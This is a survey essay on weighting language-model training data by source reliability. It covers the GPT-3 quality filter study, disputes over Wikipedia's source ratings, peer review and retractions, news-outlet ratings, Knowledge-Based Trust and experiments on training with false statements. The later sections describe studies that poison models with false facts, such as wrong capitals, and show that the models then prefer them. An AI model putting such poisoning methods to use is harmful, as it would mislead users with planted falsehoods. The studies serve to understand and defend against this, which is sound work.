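Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some language ideology. To find out which one GPT-3's developers had adopted, they rebuilt the model's quality filter from OpenAI's published description. They trained their copy on 240 million tokens of the kinds of text OpenAI had treated as good (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) and the same amount of Common Crawl. The copy told the two kinds of text apart 91.7%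 of the time on held-out text.

The researchers then needed writing by people whose circumstances they could look up, so they chose American high school newspapers. They collected 1.95 million articles from school sites that used the same template, and narrowed these to 910,000 published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 high schools. They used each school's location to link its articles to public data on the surrounding area.

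Subject and style had large effects on the score, which runs from 0 to 1. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 0.25 higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05, and doubling an article's length raised it by 0.09.

For 968 schools with suitable records, the researchers fitted a regression to each school's average score:

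score = 0.076 − 0.069R + 0.059D + 0.010 log₂H + 0.006 log₂N + 0.015P + …

R is the rural share of the county's population, D is the share of local adults with a degree, H is the median home value in dollars, and N is the number of students. P is 1 for a public school and 0 for a private one. The omitted terms cover the student-teacher ratio and two special types of school, none of which had a detectable effect.

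Each effect is modest, but together they add up. Doubling home values raises the average score by 0.01, and so does increasing the share of adults with degrees by 17 percentage points. Under the formula, the scores of two otherwise similar schools can differ by about 0.14. The higher-scoring school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The other has 250 students and is in a fully rural county, where 15% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000.

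Those two schools are near the extremes, and the regression explains only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. Public schools also scored slightly higher than private ones after the adjustments, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on privilege. The estimates also depend on which other variables are included. When the researchers added students' race, the effect of home values was no longer statistically significant. When they instead added the county's Republican vote in 2016, the rural effect also lost significance. The regression on schools didn't adjust for subject, so some of the gap may exist because students in richer or more urban places write more about national politics.

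*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the study for the claim that such filters favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. They do, but the claim can easily make the effect seem larger than it is. Later work examines more directly whose writing filters remove. For example, *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters on African American Language.

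### Three comparisons with human judgement

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with three kinds of human judgement.

One study began with about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). If the scores had the same distribution, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 8.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. This doesn't prove that the sets were identical, but the p-value and sample sizes imply that the share of articles scoring below any given threshold differed by no more than about two percentage points. One article with a score of 0.93 claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death.

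The second comparison used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an exam for people learning English. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, so the marks accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in scores. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05.

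Finally, the researchers scored books that won a Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction, novels and even fan fiction. The researchers warn that human judgements have their own biases and cite a count in which 84% of Pulitzers since 1918 went to white authors and 84% to men.

The filter measured how closely a text resembled the writing in a few well-regarded collections, so a conspiracy theory in the style of a news report could score very well. It had no information about an author's degree, employer or referees. The study is therefore good evidence against using polished prose as a proxy for quality, and it counts against text classifiers at least as much as against source weighting. If developers use reviewed text as positive examples, the classifier may learn to recognize its style rather than whether a text has been checked.

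The study doesn't directly count against giving more weight to documents that someone has reviewed, and its news comparison offers some support for doing so. The researchers took their list of reliable outlets from fact-checkers' ratings, which rank whole outlets. Weighting by that list would have separated the two groups perfectly, though only because the list defined them. This doesn't show that the ratings are right, but anyone who uses the comparison to criticise the filter has to accept that people can rank outlets by reliability.

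### The complaint that institutions share a slant

Other critics object mainly to the institutions that carry out outside checks, which they accuse of sharing a political slant. In October 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the US Senate's commerce committee, made this complaint in a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. The letter, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, links the slant to AI because every major language model has trained on Wikipedia.

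Cruz mainly criticizes a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate frequently debated sources. The list rates CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable, but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which Cruz describes as left-wing, gets a top rating, while the conservative Heritage Foundation is blacklisted. Cruz also cites Manhattan Institute research that found Wikipedia's articles attach more negative sentiment to right-leaning terms than to left-leaning ones. The ratings and sentiment could reflect bias or real differences in reliability and conduct, and neither kind of evidence can show which.

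Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger makes a stronger version of the argument. In *Abolish source blacklists*, he says that Wikipedia omits or delays true stories if only disfavoured outlets report them, and cites the Hunter Biden laptop story as an example. A corpus could be accurate in every sentence and still be slanted by what it leaves out. Giving such a corpus extra weight would magnify the omissions, and checking individual documents wouldn't reveal them. Sanger would let editors cite far more sources and have them name the source of each controversial view, which resembles the case for labelling documents during training.

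Complaints about slant don't come only from conservatives. In April 2025 the Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz (2025), a Democrat, published a letter from members of Congress about antisemitism and anti-Israel bias on Wikipedia. That letter too mentions language models that draw on the site.

A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation answered Cruz in an Ars Technica article, *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*. The lawyer said that volunteers, not the foundation, set editorial policy through public discussion, and that readers can follow the citations. This defends Wikipedia better as a website than as training data, because a model can't follow links during training.

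DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, adds that anyone can read Wikipedia's rules, argue with an editor and appeal. She contrasts this with Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia launched by Elon Musk in October 2025, which has AI-written articles and no human editors. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. Nearly 22% cited blacklisted sources, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's. These figures depend on Wikipedia's list of sources being right, so they can't be used to answer critics who say the list is biased.

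Grokipedia's entry on DiResta herself is more direct evidence. It falsely stated that her team had censored 22 million tweets, and the correction took about two weeks. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the site had stopped processing suggested edits that April. Dropping the ranking had some benefits, though. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits the site with finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

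Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, defended the ranking in an interview described by Wilmot (2026) in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, saying that a peer-reviewed medical paper would carry more weight on Wikipedia than a claim in a tabloid. Few people would object to that in medicine. The example is less helpful for political news, where editors usually have to choose between newspapers. The complaint of slant is therefore more serious for weights on news and commentary than for weights on drug trials or treaty dates.

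### Weighting the review instead of the person

Supporters of weighting can avoid much of the charge of credentialism by weighting documents by the review they have had and ignoring their authors' standing. *ANML* multiplies separate scores for verification and reputation. At the midpoints of its ranges, a peer-reviewed contribution gets 0.85 × 0.925 = 0.79 if it comes from a top contributor and 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 if it comes from a newcomer. Without the reputation factor, both would get 0.85.

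Wikipedia already largely avoids ranking editors by their standing. When its co-founder Jimmy Wales criticised the article titled "Gaza genocide" in November 2025, editors told him to argue his position and pointed out that he was just another editor.

However, an author's standing can influence the review itself. *Pandora's Box* describes an experiment in which a University of Innsbruck team asked 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student, Sabiou Inoua. The paper was the same each time, but it named only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. The version naming Smith also got the highest marks.

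An older and much-criticised study gives weaker evidence. According to *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, researchers took 12 published psychology papers from prestigious institutions, changed the names and affiliations, and sent them back to the journals that had published them. Three journals recognised their paper, and eight of the other nine rejected theirs. Nobody resubmitted a matching set under the original names, so the rejections may show that review is erratic rather than prejudiced. Erratic review would also be a problem for weighting documents by review.

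Institutional prestige may sway reviewers less than personal fame. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. But at a computing conference described in *The present and future of peer review*, reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely than those who couldn't to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. A developer could give more weight to journals that hide authors' names from referees, but would have to compile a list of them by hand, since a crawl rarely records how a document was reviewed.

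Weighting documents by their review process also does little for people who never submit to a journal. Counting volunteer checks, such as Wikipedia's, as review would help some of them, because contributors need no degree to take part.

### Graded weights and published criteria

Giving reviewed text extra weight doesn't require removing other people's writing. In the earlier example, giving the reviewed set 5% of the training run cut the web's contribution by only about 4.5%, whereas DCLM's classifier discarded nine-tenths of the documents it scored. By this measure, a filter that judges only the text can exclude far more writing than moderate source weighting does.

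Graded weights don't fully answer the charge of silencing, because the injustice Fricker describes is receiving too little credibility, which can happen to a speaker without anyone excluding her. The local historian's page would stay in the corpus, but the model would still be very unlikely to give the right year. Smaller differences in weight reduce this problem but also do less to counter popular myths.

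Developers can also publish their criteria. Gururangan and colleagues ask them to document how they select text and to give their real reasons, even if they chose a source only because it was convenient or improved a benchmark score. They also recommend a standard set of tests to show what each filter does, and suggest giving up the idea of a general-purpose corpus.

A published list of source weights would be easier to challenge than a classifier. Wikipedia's editors had published their source ratings, so Cruz and Sanger could name the ones they thought unfair. A student whose article scored badly under GPT-3's filter would have had to rebuild the filter to find out why.

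## How well authorship, review and reputation track accuracy

Publishing source weights lets critics dispute them, but settling the dispute requires evidence about how often each kind of source is right. A signal such as peer review can pass an inaccurate document (a false alarm) or fail to pick out an accurate one (a miss).

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, editors or referees have checked 200, and 95% of those are accurate. Nobody has checked the other 800, and 70% of those are accurate.

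| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Unreviewed | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| All | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

A developer who keeps only the documents that passed review raises the share of accurate documents from 75% to 95%. Only 10 of the 250 inaccurate documents passed, but the developer also discards 560 of the 750 accurate ones, or about three quarters.

Weighting avoids that loss. If every reviewed document counts w times, the accurate share of the training text is

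(190w + 560) ÷ (200w + 800)

A weight of 8 brings accuracy to 87% without discarding any documents. The benefit depends on the gap in accuracy between reviewed and unreviewed text. If only 80% of the reviewed documents were accurate, the same weight would raise accuracy from 72% to 77%.

### Errors in peer-reviewed papers

*FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and still recommended accepting the papers.

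Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for errors in 2,500 papers that had passed review at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, or at the journal TMLR. They had the language model GPT-5 list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and then check its own list. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but 24% of the ICLR papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one that might affect how readers understood the results. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, about 100 times the true number.

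The checker flagged some things that weren't mistakes and missed some that were. The researchers examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. When they planted 90 mistakes in papers of their own, it found 60% of them. If both rates held throughout, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60). This estimate is rough because the confirmed flags all came from papers with a suspected serious mistake, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

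The results show that reviewed text is far from error-free, although a wrong equation number is unlikely to teach a language model anything false about the world. They don't measure how much review helps, because the researchers didn't run the checker on rejected papers or blog posts.

### Findings that fail to replicate

A paper can be free of mistakes and still report an effect that arose by chance. Researchers check for this by trying to replicate the finding with new data.

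Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. In 49% of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. In 40% it found no significant effect, and in about 10% it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

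The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% under 13 definitions of success. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the two studies may have differed in some way that mattered. The team also chose only positive findings, which tend to overstate effects. But earlier projects had similar results. According to The New York Times (2026), researchers matched the original results for 39% of 100 psychology papers and for fewer than half of 50 cancer experiments.

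A 49% replication rate is lower than the 70% assumed for unreviewed text in the example, but the two figures measure different things. Replication projects test new findings, which are among the claims in a journal article most likely to be wrong, and don't count the dozens of settled facts the same article may also state. A blog post that repeats a doubtful finding is no more accurate than the paper it came from, so low replication rates aren't a reason to prefer unreviewed text.

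"Peer-reviewed" may be too coarse a label, since the papers that failed to replicate had also passed review. People can do better by judging particular findings. The replications were part of a larger project called SCORE, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of human forecasters predicted 76% and 78% of outcomes correctly. None of the three automated systems was consistently effective. Different measures of credibility were also only weakly related, so a developer can't assume that one represents the rest.

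### Authors' records and retracted work

There is less direct evidence on whether authors of higher standing are more accurate, but retractions show how a publication record can mislead. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study of more than 170 articles by a single author, in which retractions and other public warnings did not seem to stop researchers from citing the problematic papers. A reputation score based on citations would therefore have kept crediting the author for those papers.

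Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, counted 674 papers in 2005 that cited work retracted in an earlier year, and 13,927 in 2024. The literature had not quite tripled over that period, so the share of such papers rose from about 0.2% to 1.4%.

Papers that cite retracted work rarely mention the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after they were withdrawn, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. A model trained on these passages will learn from text that mostly treats the retracted work as sound.

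A retracted paper may not carry a warning. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* examined a sample of 120 retracted papers and found that 98 had a clear label on at least one public version, though not necessarily on all. A crawler could easily collect an unlabelled copy, so *ANML*'s very low weight for retracted contributions is useful only if the developer also matches papers against a list of retractions. This check is simple for journal articles, but it doesn't identify web pages that repeat their findings.

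Wikipedia's editors also have trouble keeping up with retractions. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.7 years. The study counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or added a visible warning to the article itself, not just a notice in the reference list. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives medians of about five years for the health sciences and over seven for the life sciences.

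Corrections tended to take longer for papers with more academic citations. This somewhat supports the complaint that high standing makes errors harder to correct. The effect on Wikipedia's overall accuracy is probably small, because retracted papers make up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.6 million papers it cites, and a sentence can still be true when its source is wrong.

### Ratings of news outlets

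GPT-3's quality filter gave reliable and unreliable news similar scores, so developers who care about accuracy in news need an outside measure of it. Several organisations sell or publish reliability ratings for whole outlets.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, a single combined score accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings.

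Raters still disagreed sharply about some sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, Common Dreams got 0.75 from the website Media Bias/Fact Check but 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers. The effect of a cutoff also depends on whose ratings are used. A cutoff of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, which had rated a different mixture of good and bad sites.

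Ratings also change over time. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) audits the ratings of NewsGuard, which scores news sites out of 100. Updates to NewsGuard's database can greatly change how much news counts as "untrustworthy", so the Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, recommends using the score instead of a yes-or-no label. This advice suits source weighting, which can use a score directly.

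Agreement among raters isn't proof of accuracy. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains that NewsGuard's nine criteria include whether a site publishes false content, corrects errors, and separates news from opinion. An outlet's score is therefore not the percentage of its statements that are true. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that any bias shared by all the raters would remain in their combined score.

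Outlet ratings are also limited because they assign the same quality to everything an outlet publishes. Low-rated sites often reprint accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press, and a low weight would also apply to those stories. Highly rated outlets can publish accurate stories that leave a false impression. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes research on Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Unflagged sceptical content, which included factual reports of rare deaths, did 46 times more to discourage vaccination than posts that fact-checkers had flagged. The research measured persuasion and reach rather than accuracy, but it shows a kind of harm that outlet ratings would miss.

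### Knowledge-Based Trust

Human raters can cover only thousands of sites. A team at Google tried to score millions by checking the facts each site states (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015, *Knowledge-Based Trust*). Their software first reduced web pages to simple facts with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

They define a source's accuracy, A, as the probability that a value it gives is correct. At the start, nobody knows which sources are accurate or which values are correct, so the method estimates each from the other. Every source begins with the same accuracy, usually 0.8, and casts a vote for each value it states. The strength of the vote is

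ln(nA ÷ (1 − A))

where n is the number of possible wrong values. The method adds up the votes for each value and converts the totals into probabilities:

p(v) = e^(votes for v) ÷ Σ e^(votes for each possible value)

Each source's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it states. The method then repeats the vote with the new accuracies until they converge.

In the researchers' example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong values, each vote has a weight of 2.7. The totals are 10.8 for "American" and 5.4 for "Kenyan", so the probability of "American" is 0.995. The model then lowers its accuracy estimate for the two "Kenyan" pages, and their votes count for less on every other question. Another layer of the model estimates whether a page states a fact or the software misread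 it, since misreadings are far more common than errors on the pages themselves.

The team applied Knowledge-Based Trust to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages on 5.6 million sites. For 2,000 random sites, the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, the link-based measure that also failed to pick out better training data. The researchers examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the extracted facts were trivial, off-topic or misread, not because the sites were wrong. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for Knowledge-Based Trust.

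This is good evidence that popularity and accuracy are different, and that obscure sites can be accurate. But the method covers only a small part of what people write. The software could find five or more usable facts on about 6% of the collection's more than two billion pages, and it could not score text such as an explanation of how to cut a screw thread.

In the treaty example, which has 40 false pages and 5 reviewed ones, its formula gives a reviewed page's vote a weight of 5.2 and an unreviewed page's a weight of 3.1. This assumes accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70 and ten possible wrong years. The reviewed page counts only 1.7 times as much, but it would need to count 8 times as much for the 5 reviewed pages to match the 40 false ones. Raising the reviewed pages' accuracy to 99.9% would increase the ratio only to 2.9.

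The 40 pages outweigh the five reviewed ones because the formula treats them as independent, and agreement among 40 independent sources is strong evidence. But pages that repeat a myth have usually copied it. If the 40 traced back to eight or fewer independent originals, the five reviewed pages would outweigh them. Much of the case for giving reviewed pages a large weight therefore rests on copying among the other pages rather than on the accuracy of review. Dong and colleagues note that some websites take their data from others, and that detecting such copying among billions of sources was still an open problem.

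### Reliability inferred from Wikipedia's edits

Wikipedia's editors leave a record of their judgements whenever they add or remove a citation. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) uses this record to predict which sites the editors consider reliable. It takes its reliability labels from the English edition's published list of source ratings. The model uses 52 measures of editing behaviour, such as how long a site's links stay in articles and who removes them, and doesn't read any text.

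A site was more likely to be unreliable if registered users tended to be the ones removing links to it, and more likely to be reliable if those links lasted. On English articles about climate change, the model identified 83% of the unreliable sites, and 17% of the sites it flagged were actually reliable. Results were weaker in languages with fewer editors, though training on many languages at once helped.

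One of the model's errors was to classify ResearchGate, a site where researchers post their papers, as reliable. Wikipedia's list rates it as unreliable because anyone can upload work without review. Editors often link to it anyway, possibly because it offers free copies of paywalled papers. A copy of a reviewed paper is as accurate on ResearchGate as in the journal, so the editing record may be a better guide here than the rating.

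The model predicts the opinions of Wikipedia's editors, and it predicted Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings poorly. Only 32% of the sites it marked as low in credibility were rated low by Media Bias/Fact Check. This seems to conflict with the broad agreement that Lin and colleagues found among raters. The difference may arise because Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only 272 of the 1,156 sources on Wikipedia's list, and many of those sources aren't news outlets.

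### Weights by subject and by claim

One score per source can mislead even if it is correct on average. Suppose a financial newspaper gets 98% of its claims about companies right and 70% of its claims about medicine. If nine-tenths of its claims concern companies and the rest concern medicine, its overall accuracy is about 95%. A pharmacists' forum that gets 90% of its claims about drugs right would have a lower score and so a lower weight, even though it is the better source on drug doses by 20 points.

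Wikipedia's editors seem to treat sources differently by subject. They list HuffPost as fairly reliable on non-political topics, but D'Ignazi and colleagues' model gave it only a 7% chance of being reliable when trained on COVID-19 articles.

A field-level weight would replace the single score with one for each combination of source and subject. Dong and colleagues' method allows this, since it can score a whole site, one kind of fact on that site, or one kind of fact on a single page. But finer categories contain fewer facts. A site that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting five facts out of five right, and so looking perfect. When a category has too few facts, the method merges it into the next broader one. For example, it would combine two birth dates, two birthplaces and two genders from one site into a single group of six facts.

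Claim-level weights go further and vary within a document. The training loss is already a sum over tokens, so a developer could give each token its own coefficient cₜ:

ℓ = −Σₜ cₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

An article with one wrong date could then keep its full weight everywhere except at the date.

Finding the coefficients is much harder than applying them. Fact-checkers generally agree about individual claims (Fetzer, 2023, *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say*), but they can check only a small fraction of what people publish.

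Automatic scores for individual statements can easily end up reflecting the outlet's reputation. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rate statements from 0.1 to 1. The training labels started from a weighted average of three outlet ratings, so a true statement from a poorly rated outlet began with a low score. To create less reliable examples, the researchers damaged some of the text and multiplied its score by a fixed factor. Swapping words for their opposites, for instance, reduced the score to 40% of its starting value. A model trained this way may learn to detect damaged text better than false claims.

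Error checkers like the one Bianchi and colleagues built are more promising because they look at the claims themselves. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter a lot if a developer plans to reduce the weight of everything a checker flags.

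The rates that Bianchi and colleagues measured can be applied to the 1,000 documents. A checker that found 60% of the 250 inaccurate documents, and was right about 83% of those it flagged, would flag 150 inaccurate documents and about 30 accurate ones. Dropping them all would raise the share of accurate documents from 75% to 88% and lose 4% of the accurate documents, whereas keeping only reviewed text would lose 75% of them.

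The checker might do worse on ordinary web pages, where claims are vaguer than the formulas in a paper. It also had no search tool, so it could rely only on what GPT-5 had learned in training. If GPT-5 had learned the wrong treaty year from the 40 pages, the checker could flag the five correct pages as mistaken.

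## Whether the choice of sources makes a model more accurate

A more accurate corpus doesn't automatically produce a more accurate model, partly because "accurate" can mean several things. Suppose someone asks a model for the year of a treaty. If accuracy means storing more facts, a more accurate model is more likely to have stored a year at all. If it means favoring true claims over false ones, the model will give the right year even if its training text also contained a wrong one. If it means not inventing facts, the model will answer "I don't know" when it has stored no year.

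Supporters of source weighting mainly promise the second kind of accuracy, a preference for truth. Most benchmarks, including MMLU, mainly measure the first.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) measured how strongly a model prefers correct answers when wrong ones are equally common in its training text. The text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. In one version the errors were random, while in the other a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type.

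The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This can make a model look better than it is. If a model puts half of its probability on the correct answer and divides the other half evenly among 12 possible errors, each error gets only 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.04. The correct answer wins every comparison, although the model has no preference between right and wrong. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with every error that could have occurred:

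share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + Σ P(errorᵢ))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many forms the errors take.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share for the correct answer | Random errors: usual one-to-one test | One false rule: share for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
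| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave correct answers more probability than random errors, but the difference was much smaller than the usual test implies. It did not give correct answers more probability than answers that followed the consistent rule. The figures in the last column fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false answers were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. The figures for small models are very low because these models assign probability to answers they have never seen, not because they favor errors. In a related test, the smallest model gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%, even after training on no errors.

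The proportion of correct solutions in the training text also matters. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer still received 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give. But when 60% of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

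In the treaty example, if the 40 false pages all give the same wrong year, simple counting assigns that year a probability of 0.89. If they give 40 different wrong years, each gets about 0.02 and the right year gets 5 ÷ 45 = 0.11. The right year is then the most likely answer, even without source weighting.

### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov then tested errors that vary from problem to problem but follow a pattern. The false answer was the correct product plus a number from a table of ten, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model can learn this pattern. Other versions used two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or a calculation so complicated that no model learned it.

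Krestnikov scored all these versions against the same kind of set of possible errors, in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer received 54.5–56.8% of the probability with random errors, but only 43.1–44.7% with the one-digit pattern. It received just below 50% with the two- and three-digit patterns, and 53.2–56.1% with the pattern that no model learned, much like random errors.

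The one-digit result may show that the models became less certain of their arithmetic, rather than that they adopted the false rule. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still held 65.1% against the specific error the rule produces, and the rest of the lost probability went to other wrong answers. One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, did worse than expected. The correct answer held 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov can't explain the exception. The experiments also don't establish the cause named in the title, that models favour truth because it compresses better.

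By analogy, training may discount a source with scattered errors more easily than one that errs systematically. When forum users misremember dates in different ways, their errors partly cancel out. A history site that converts every date from an old calendar by the same faulty method produces errors that a model can predict. If the analogy holds, a source's error rate isn't enough to set its weight, because a few errors that follow one pattern could do more harm than many unrelated ones. Reviewed sources can also share a pattern of errors, since several encyclopaedias can copy from one textbook.

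The analogy is loose because a model can work out a product from the numbers in the problem, but it can't derive a treaty's date. Krestnikov did try one version with ordinary text, replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs, models preferred the true version of an unseen paragraph in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs, no better than guessing.

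When two sources conflict, a model can learn to favor one if other text supports it. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes fine-tuning data in which two named news outlets disagreed about invented chatbots. Other passages, with no outlet named, matched one outlet more often than the other, and models learned to give that outlet's answers. As in the experiments on implicit meta-learning, the models favored the source that agreed more with the rest of the training text, and that text isn't necessarily accurate.

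### Adding false statements about capitals

Adding inaccurate text to the training data tests its effect more directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight already trained models on text that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The main dose was 1,000 statements per country. Control models were trained on the same text in the same order, except that the statements named the true capital. The comparison therefore separates the effect of false statements from the effects of style, length and amount of text.

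Two tests measured the models' preferences. The direct test compared the probabilities a model gave to the true and the false capital at the end of a simple sentence. The other test was a game with eight city cards. The model answered seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule then chose the card that best fitted its answers. The rule could tolerate one wrong answer. The training text never mentioned the game.

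| Model | Direct test: false capital preferred | Game: false capital chosen after true / false training | Game: correct capital chosen after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

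All eight models favored the false capital at least 95.8% of the time in the direct test, but they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often in the game. A likely reason is that the models had already learned the true capitals from many documents, and the new statements taught them to complete one kind of sentence without replacing everything else they knew. Gemma's correct choices fell by 26 points, far more than its choices of the false capital rose, so the false statements also caused other mistakes.

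The direct test could also miss damage. At a dose of 500, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on this test in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital.

Correcting the false statements had mixed results. In one experiment, the researchers replaced true statements with false ones, then trained the model on the true ones. The model went back to preferring the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but it won only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. A control model with the same correction won 88.4%. In a second experiment, the researchers added false statements alongside true ones. That model won 88.8% of games before correction and 82.7% after. The corrected model sometimes did better than its control and sometimes worse. A web corpus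 usually contains both versions of a disputed fact, so the second experiment is probably the better guide to source weighting. Both experiments used a single model and three runs.

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) try to correct the balance during pretraining. They describe the problem as "low-probability truth" and "high-probability falsehood", as with the two treaty years. Their method searches for falsehoods to which the model assigns high probability and lowers that probability, so that the truth can become more probable. It reduced false answers on three public benchmarks. Because the method works on claims, a developer doesn't have to decide which sources to trust.

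### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people for various offences and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts claimed there had been more than 180 arrests for arson.

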